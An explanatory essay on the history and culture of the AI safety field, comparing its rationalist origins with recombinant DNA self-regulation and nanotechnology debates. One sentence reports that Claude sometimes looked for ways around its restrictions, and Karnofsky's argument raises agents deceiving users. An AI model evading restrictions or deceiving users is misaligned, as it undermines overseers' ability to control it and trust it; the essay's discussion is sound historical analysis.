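Yudkowsky found his first followers by blogging, and many AI safety researchers still post their results on LessWrong or its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum, before or instead of sending them to a journal. They give the chance of catastrophe as a percentage, and will discuss almost any idea, even an odd one, if somebody argues for it carefully. Many of those in London and around San Francisco also live together and date one another. A field founded at UC Berkeley would have had fewer of these habits, though Bostrom's institute at Oxford shared several of them.

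### A closed circle

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined the field's forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions to study how its members come to agree on what they know. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that the long-run future should come first) had merged into one community, in which recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They describe an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, and takes a job building language models while reading safety papers on the forums in the evenings. Almost everyone who teaches this student about AI risk already believes in it.

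According to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which proposes a code of conduct for the field, Ahmed and colleagues found that the field's members rely heavily on trust and reputation, and that a fairly small group has strong influence on policy. Such a group could easily share mistakes. But Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine other communities in depth, so their study can't show whether a field founded by academics would have been more open.

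*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2026) examines 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on AI safety or AI ethics. AI ethics has stronger academic roots and studies harms such as discrimination. In 83.1% of collaborations, both authors came from the same field. That figure would be about 50% if the two fields were equal in size and people chose co-authors at random. More than 85% of the connections between the fields came from just 5% of the papers.

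But the ethics researchers worked among themselves almost as often as safety researchers did (68.2% of the time, compared with 73.5%), so academic roots evidently don't prevent a field from becoming insular. The study left out preprints and forum posts, however, so it probably understates how isolated some safety researchers are.

### Speed and scrutiny

Safety researchers had practical reasons to avoid journals. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* reports that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a long time for someone who expects human-level AI within two years. Peer review in machine learning is also poor, because reviewers are unpaid and overworked, and some hand the job to ChatGPT. A forum post can get detailed criticism much sooner. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, the new name of Open Philanthropy, which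 also funds much of the field.)

The drawback is that the criticism mostly comes from friends. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual academic venues. Some said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them. Others said they were too busy or didn't know how to write academic papers. Natural language processing researchers have complained that newcomers from the safety field keep rediscovering their methods.

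Explicit probabilities also have benefits and drawbacks. If one person puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% and another at 50%, they know how much they disagree, which they might not if both called it "a serious risk". Probabilities let other people check a forecaster's record. If she gives 80% to each of fifty events, about forty should happen. But nobody can check a forecast of extinction this way. One critic in an online discussion complained that effective altruists often put made-up numbers into a simple model and present the frightening result as a forecast. The critic thought a bad model was often worse than none because it looked rigorous.

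Many people in the field believe that Yudkowsky's emphasis on clear reasoning protected it from worse habits. When one of them said so, a reader pointed out that most subcultures think this well of themselves. The community's treatment of a serious critic is better evidence of whether it did.

### Karnofsky's critique

In 2012 Karnofsky, then at GiveWell, explained on LessWrong why he would not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute. He thought that even a "Friendly" superintelligence would be extremely dangerous. If the institute built one, believed it had an airtight argument for its safety, and had 100 brilliant experts check that argument, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

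Karnofsky proposed building tools instead of agents. A tool such as Google Maps works out the best route and shows it to the driver, who can ignore it. It has no goal of getting the driver anywhere, so deceiving the driver would serve no purpose. An agent would carry out its plan itself. Karnofsky complained that the institute simply assumed advanced AI would be an agent.

Karnofsky was also unimpressed by the institute. Its best-known supporters, Thiel and Kurzweil, did not seem to share its views. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from it, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Its staff seemed to think themselves unusually rational but had achieved little. He enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays on rationality and agreed with most of them, but he noted that someone can write well about basketball without being able to play. He suspected that the staff's confidence in their own rationality did damage.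 When outsiders rejected their arguments, they often seemed to conclude that the outsiders reasoned badly, instead of improving the arguments.

The replies under *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* were surprisingly frank. Muehlhauser, the institute's new director, agreed that it had been badly run. When he phoned its advisers, most said that nobody there had asked for their advice before. Yudkowsky wrote that he had known he could not run the institute, and that the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded. He conceded less on the technical point, arguing that calling a machine a tool does not make the mathematics of its safety much easier to get right.

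A systems administrator gave a more practical answer. The administrator automated jobs by writing a program that answered a question and, once it did so reliably, letting it act with as little human input as possible. Companies later did much the same with language models, which at first mostly answered questions and now carry out long tasks by themselves. Karnofsky was right that tools would come first and give people something to experiment on, but he underestimated how much people would want their tools to act.

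A university would have had better accountants, and academic reviewers might have demanded clearer arguments years earlier. But few academic institutes would have publicly admitted so much to someone who had just advised donors not to fund them. Several readers admired the post by Karnofsky, who later led the field's largest donor, and one wrote that he was the type of person the institute needed to hire.

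### What seventeen insiders regretted

A decade later, people in the field were making some of the same complaints. McLean's *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a project for the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024. McLean asked them how human-level AI might arrive, how it could cause a catastrophe, what might prevent one, and what mistakes the movement had made. He looked for senior people with varied opinions and backgrounds, but also for people he could easily reach. All 17 took existential risk at least somewhat seriously. Many of them criticised MIRI, but nobody from MIRI was available for an interview.

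The numbers below are minimums, because not every subject came up in every interview. The last column is a judgement about what would have happened without Yudkowsky.

| Mistake | Named by | Would another origin have avoided it? |
|---|---|---|
| Relying too much on abstract argument | 9 | Partly, though Bostrom argued in much the same way |
| Insularity | 8 | Partly, though AI ethics is insular too |
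| Communicating badly with outsiders | 6 | Probably |
| Helping to create the leading AI companies | 5 | Partly, because Legg and Musk had their own reasons |
| Deferring to a few leaders | 4 | Doubtful, because professors have followers too |
| Neglecting governments and the public | 3 | Probably |

Some of these mistakes made more sense at the time. Evan Hubinger, defending MIRI's theoretical work, said that MIRI did most of it before researchers had highly capable general models to experiment on. Academic founders would also have lacked such models, and might have studied weaker programs instead.

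The complaint about insularity is harder to excuse. Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI, said that computer scientists often assume everyone shares a set of "human values", whereas social scientists think norms come from how people interact and keep changing. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because some people didn't want newcomers they considered stupid. A university department would also have turned many people away, but based on their qualifications, and it would have had social scientists nearby.

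McLean's interviews can't show whether people in an academic field would have had fewer regrets. The experts knew their own movement's faults well, but had no reason to list the faults an academic field might have had.

### Writing rules or founding companies

Daniel Filan, another of McLean's experts, compared the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic to a world in which people who worried about climate change had started the three biggest oil companies. Academics would have been less likely to found AI companies, because they already had salaries and few believed strongly enough in human-level AI to leave their jobs and build it.

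Yudkowsky argued that careful people should build advanced AI first, but Bostrom and Legg had both argued for something similar. People who think somebody will build a dangerous machine anyway will naturally want to build it themselves.

The movement's neglect of government has more to do with the circles Yudkowsky came from. Jamie Bernardi told McLean that rationalists generally distrusted governments and doubted that people could coordinate. Elmore thought they wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work. Computer science professors enjoy it too, but engineers who work on aircraft or medical devices are used to regulators and would probably have started writing standards much sooner.

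Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, makes this case with a joke about drones. The United States regulated drones through a slow, boring process in which experienced aviation engineers studied how drones might hit airliners or fall on people. Greenwood asks readers to imagine that the country had instead paid drone bloggers to study whether superintelligent dogs might grow thumbs and use drones to exterminate humanity.

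The joke is fair about known hazards, which people with experience of accidents understand best. It is less fair about AI, because aviation engineers could learn from a century of crashes, and drones do not look for ways around their restrictions, whereas Anthropic had reported by October 2026 that Claude sometimes did.

Academic founders might not have been independent of the companies, either. Hinton worked for Google, LeCun for Meta and Horvitz for Microsoft. Such people might have written better standards, but their employers would have had a say in them. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set a much lower bar for claims about AI's benefits than for claims about its downsides. Universities have a milder form of this problem. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes an argument that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists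 limit what computer scientists can say in their own publications.

Without Yudkowsky, the field would probably have produced more standards and fewer companies. Its members would have been more likely to advise Google or Microsoft than to start a competitor.

### The quarrel of 2026

In 2026 people inside and outside the movement argued about whether it had become part of the industry it was supposed to restrain. The most detailed criticism from inside is Richard Ngo's *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026). Ngo, who joined OpenAI in 2021, argued that safety researchers had done a great deal to make AI more capable, and that their way of reasoning had let them excuse it.

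They judged research by its expected consequences, which depend on what would have happened otherwise. Someone who wanted to build a more powerful model could say that another company would build it anyway, and nobody could prove them wrong. If three companies all reason like this, each can be right that its own withdrawal would change little, even though all three withdrawing would change a great deal. Ngo pointed out that when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, its most likely rivals were also people who said they cared about alignment.

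Another common argument drew on the idea of an overhang from Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson. Some researchers wanted to make the easy improvements early so that AI would not advance suddenly later. Ngo objected that safety researchers had applied this argument in turn to better algorithms, more investment and greater public understanding. Each time, he said, they assumed that something else would hold progress back, until very little was left that could.

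Ngo also blamed the community for giving leaders like Altman the benefit of the doubt for years and being afraid to criticise them publicly. He was horrified to discover later that he had once voted down a post about this silence, probably because he feared it would alienate OpenAI. So the community, which had welcomed Karnofsky's criticism of a small, poor institute, found it much harder to criticise rich companies where many of its members worked.

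Ngo had made the broader case in *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment*, and readers disputed it there. One suggested that making AI more capable was easier than aligning it, and that drawing attention to advanced AI was bound to make some people race to build it. If so, it is not clear that the movement had a better option. Another thought the world was better off with Anthropic because it had done more alignment research than whichever company would have taken its place, and would probably support efforts to pause.

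Wei Dai, who had argued about strategy with Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, for years, replied that MIRI itself had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan at least failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand intelligence, and MIRI never got past that step. That is a reasonable defence of what MIRI did, but it doesn't make the plan good. The people who founded AI companies shared MIRI's ambition, but they had more money and were less patient.

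Critics outside the movement disagreed about what was wrong with it. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) argued from the left that the movement's money increasingly goes to its own members. It noted that Manifund, which raises money for effective altruist projects, had hired Caroline Ellison, who was convicted of fraud after the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency businesses. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argued that the movement was too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI, and wanted humanists to take over. Rao (2026), in *EA Safety*, had watched the movement grow from a blog into a set of powerful institutions and now thought it too consequential to ignore.

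The Trump administration made nearly the opposite complaint, that effective altruists were spreading fear of AI. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that critics called the complaint a distraction from the public's own growing worries. Professors might have been harder to mock than bloggers, but they would not have escaped such attacks. Politicians have attacked climate scientists for decades despite the scientists' strong credentials.

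### One ideology?

The philosopher Émile Torres thinks that the safety movement and the race to build AI come from the same ideology. Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru call it TESCREAL, an acronym for seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Their members tend to believe that technology could give humanity or its successors an immense and wonderful future. Someone who believes this has reason to build superintelligence and to worry that a badly built one would ruin that future.

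The clearest example is Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* (Torres, 2026) calls the company basically an effective altruist organisation and warns that its IPO will bring the movement billions of dollars. *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL* (Torres, 2026) discusses a *New York Times* profile of Dario Amodei, according to which Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both shaped his worldview. In 2007 Amodei was telling a friend about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*.

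If Torres is right, removing Yudkowsky would change less than his admirers or critics think. Kurzweil would still have written his books, the Extropians would still have had their mailing list, and both would still have given ambitious people a reason to build superintelligence. The only difference might be that those people would have heard less about the danger.

Torres's own history, however, suggests that a person can hold one half of the ideology without the other. Torres read the same book in about 2006 and was at first appalled, because Kurzweil gave civilisation only a better than even chance of surviving the century. They then decided that nobody could stop the technology, embraced it, and worked as a research assistant on Kurzweil's sequel. They now reject the idea that the technology is inevitable. One reader went from fear to enthusiasm to opposition, so we can infer little from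 common origins about what somebody will end up doing.

Torres's theory also explains the founders' motives better than it explains their funding. Google, Microsoft and Meta spend heavily on AI because they expect to profit from it, and their shareholders do not need to believe in a cosmic future. Without the ideology, companies might have started the race later, but they would have been unlikely to stay out of it once a chatbot had attracted a hundred million users.

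### When molecular biologists stopped work

Recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, is the best-known case of leading scientists restraining their own field. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to insert DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher in New York, heard about the plan and called Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment.

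In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, some of whom had invented the new methods, published a letter asking scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until they understood the risks. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to put off the most dangerous experiments and resume most of the other work, under precautions that depended on the estimated danger. Riskier experiments needed more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, issued similar guidelines in 1976.

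This case gives some reason to think that professors could have founded AI safety successfully. The biologists acted on an argument, before anyone had fallen ill, and they had the standing to make others listen. Official rules followed two years after their letter.

The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 were worried about experiments they could do the following month. When AI researchers met there in 2009, most of them thought superintelligence was far away or would never come. The biologists also had little to lose by waiting seven months, since nobody yet had a product to sell. And a single agency could cut off funding to many who broke the rules, whereas AI companies pay for their own research.

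The biologists' financial interests soon changed. Herbert Boyer signed the 1974 letter and in 1976 co-founded Genentech, one of the first companies to make drugs with the new methods. The official guidelines applied to scientists with government grants, and companies followed them voluntarily. When Congress considered turning them into law, many scientists lobbied against it, and none of the bills passed. Insiders were willing to make rules for themselves but did not want anyone else in charge. They also chose which dangers to discuss, and the organisers of Asilomar had kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda.

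The rules also never faced a hard test, because the experiments turned out to be much safer than the biologists had feared. The agency began to relax its guidelines within a few years. Nobody knows whether Genentech would have stopped if a profitable experiment had looked dangerous.

The AI letter of March 2023, which Bengio signed, called for a six-month pause, about as long as the biologists had waited. No leading company paused. Berg and his colleagues ran some of the laboratories that would have to stop, but most people who signed the 2023 letter did not run AI companies. Elon Musk signed it and started a new AI company the same year. A pause like the biologists' would have required leading AI researchers to become alarmed before there was an industry, perhaps in 2010, and even Russell was not convinced until 2013.

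### The outsider who named nanotechnology

Nanotechnology had a founder much more like Yudkowsky. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular machines called assemblers, which could build almost anything from atoms, including copies of themselves. He imagined one that copied itself in 1,000 seconds. If each copy did the same, there would be about 69 billion assemblers after ten hours, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of materials. Drexler co-founded the Foresight Institute to help people prepare for such dangers.

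Eric Drexler had many readers among transhumanists, but he also took a doctorate at MIT and turned his ideas into a technical book, *Nanosystems* (1992). Yudkowsky's critics often wished that Yudkowsky had done the same kind of academic work.

This did little to help Drexler. In 2000 the American government announced the National Nanotechnology Initiative, which was soon spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It defined nanotechnology mainly by size, so chemists and materials scientists could apply for money for work unrelated to assemblers. A few months later Bill Joy's article in *Wired* made Drexler's worst-case scenario famous, and researchers with new grants had good reason to distance themselves from it.

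Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist, became Drexler's main opponent. He had urged Congress to fund the initiative and co-founded a company to make carbon nanotubes. He argued that assemblers were impossible because their "fingers" would stick to atoms and be too fat to fit among them. Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. In their last exchange, in 2003, Smalley accused Drexler of frightening children. The initiative went on to fund research into whether tiny particles are poisonous, a real danger that had little to do with the one Drexler had raised.

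Without Yudkowsky, AI safety could easily have sidelined the risk of extinction. If government agencies had funded the field after ChatGPT, researchers would have had plenty of respectable work on bias, privacy and reliability, and anyone who brought up extinction might have embarrassed them. In reality, the field had donors such as Tallinn, who shared Yudkowsky's fear and could pay people to keep studying it. Those donors made the field insular, but they also made it hard for anyone to push its founding worry aside.

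The comparison is unfair to chemists in one respect, because nobody has built an assembler and Smalley may have been right about the chemistry, whatever his commercial interests. Drexler later said that useful molecular factories would not need machines that copy themselves in the wild. Chemists could ignore Drexler without consequence, but less than twenty years after 2005, AI researchers who had ignored Yudkowsky that year were faced with machines that could hold a conversation.

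Drexler eventually joined Bostrom's institute in Oxford. In 2019 he published a report there proposing that people build advanced AI as a collection of separate services instead of a single agent, much as Karnofsky had suggested to Yudkowsky's institute seven years earlier.
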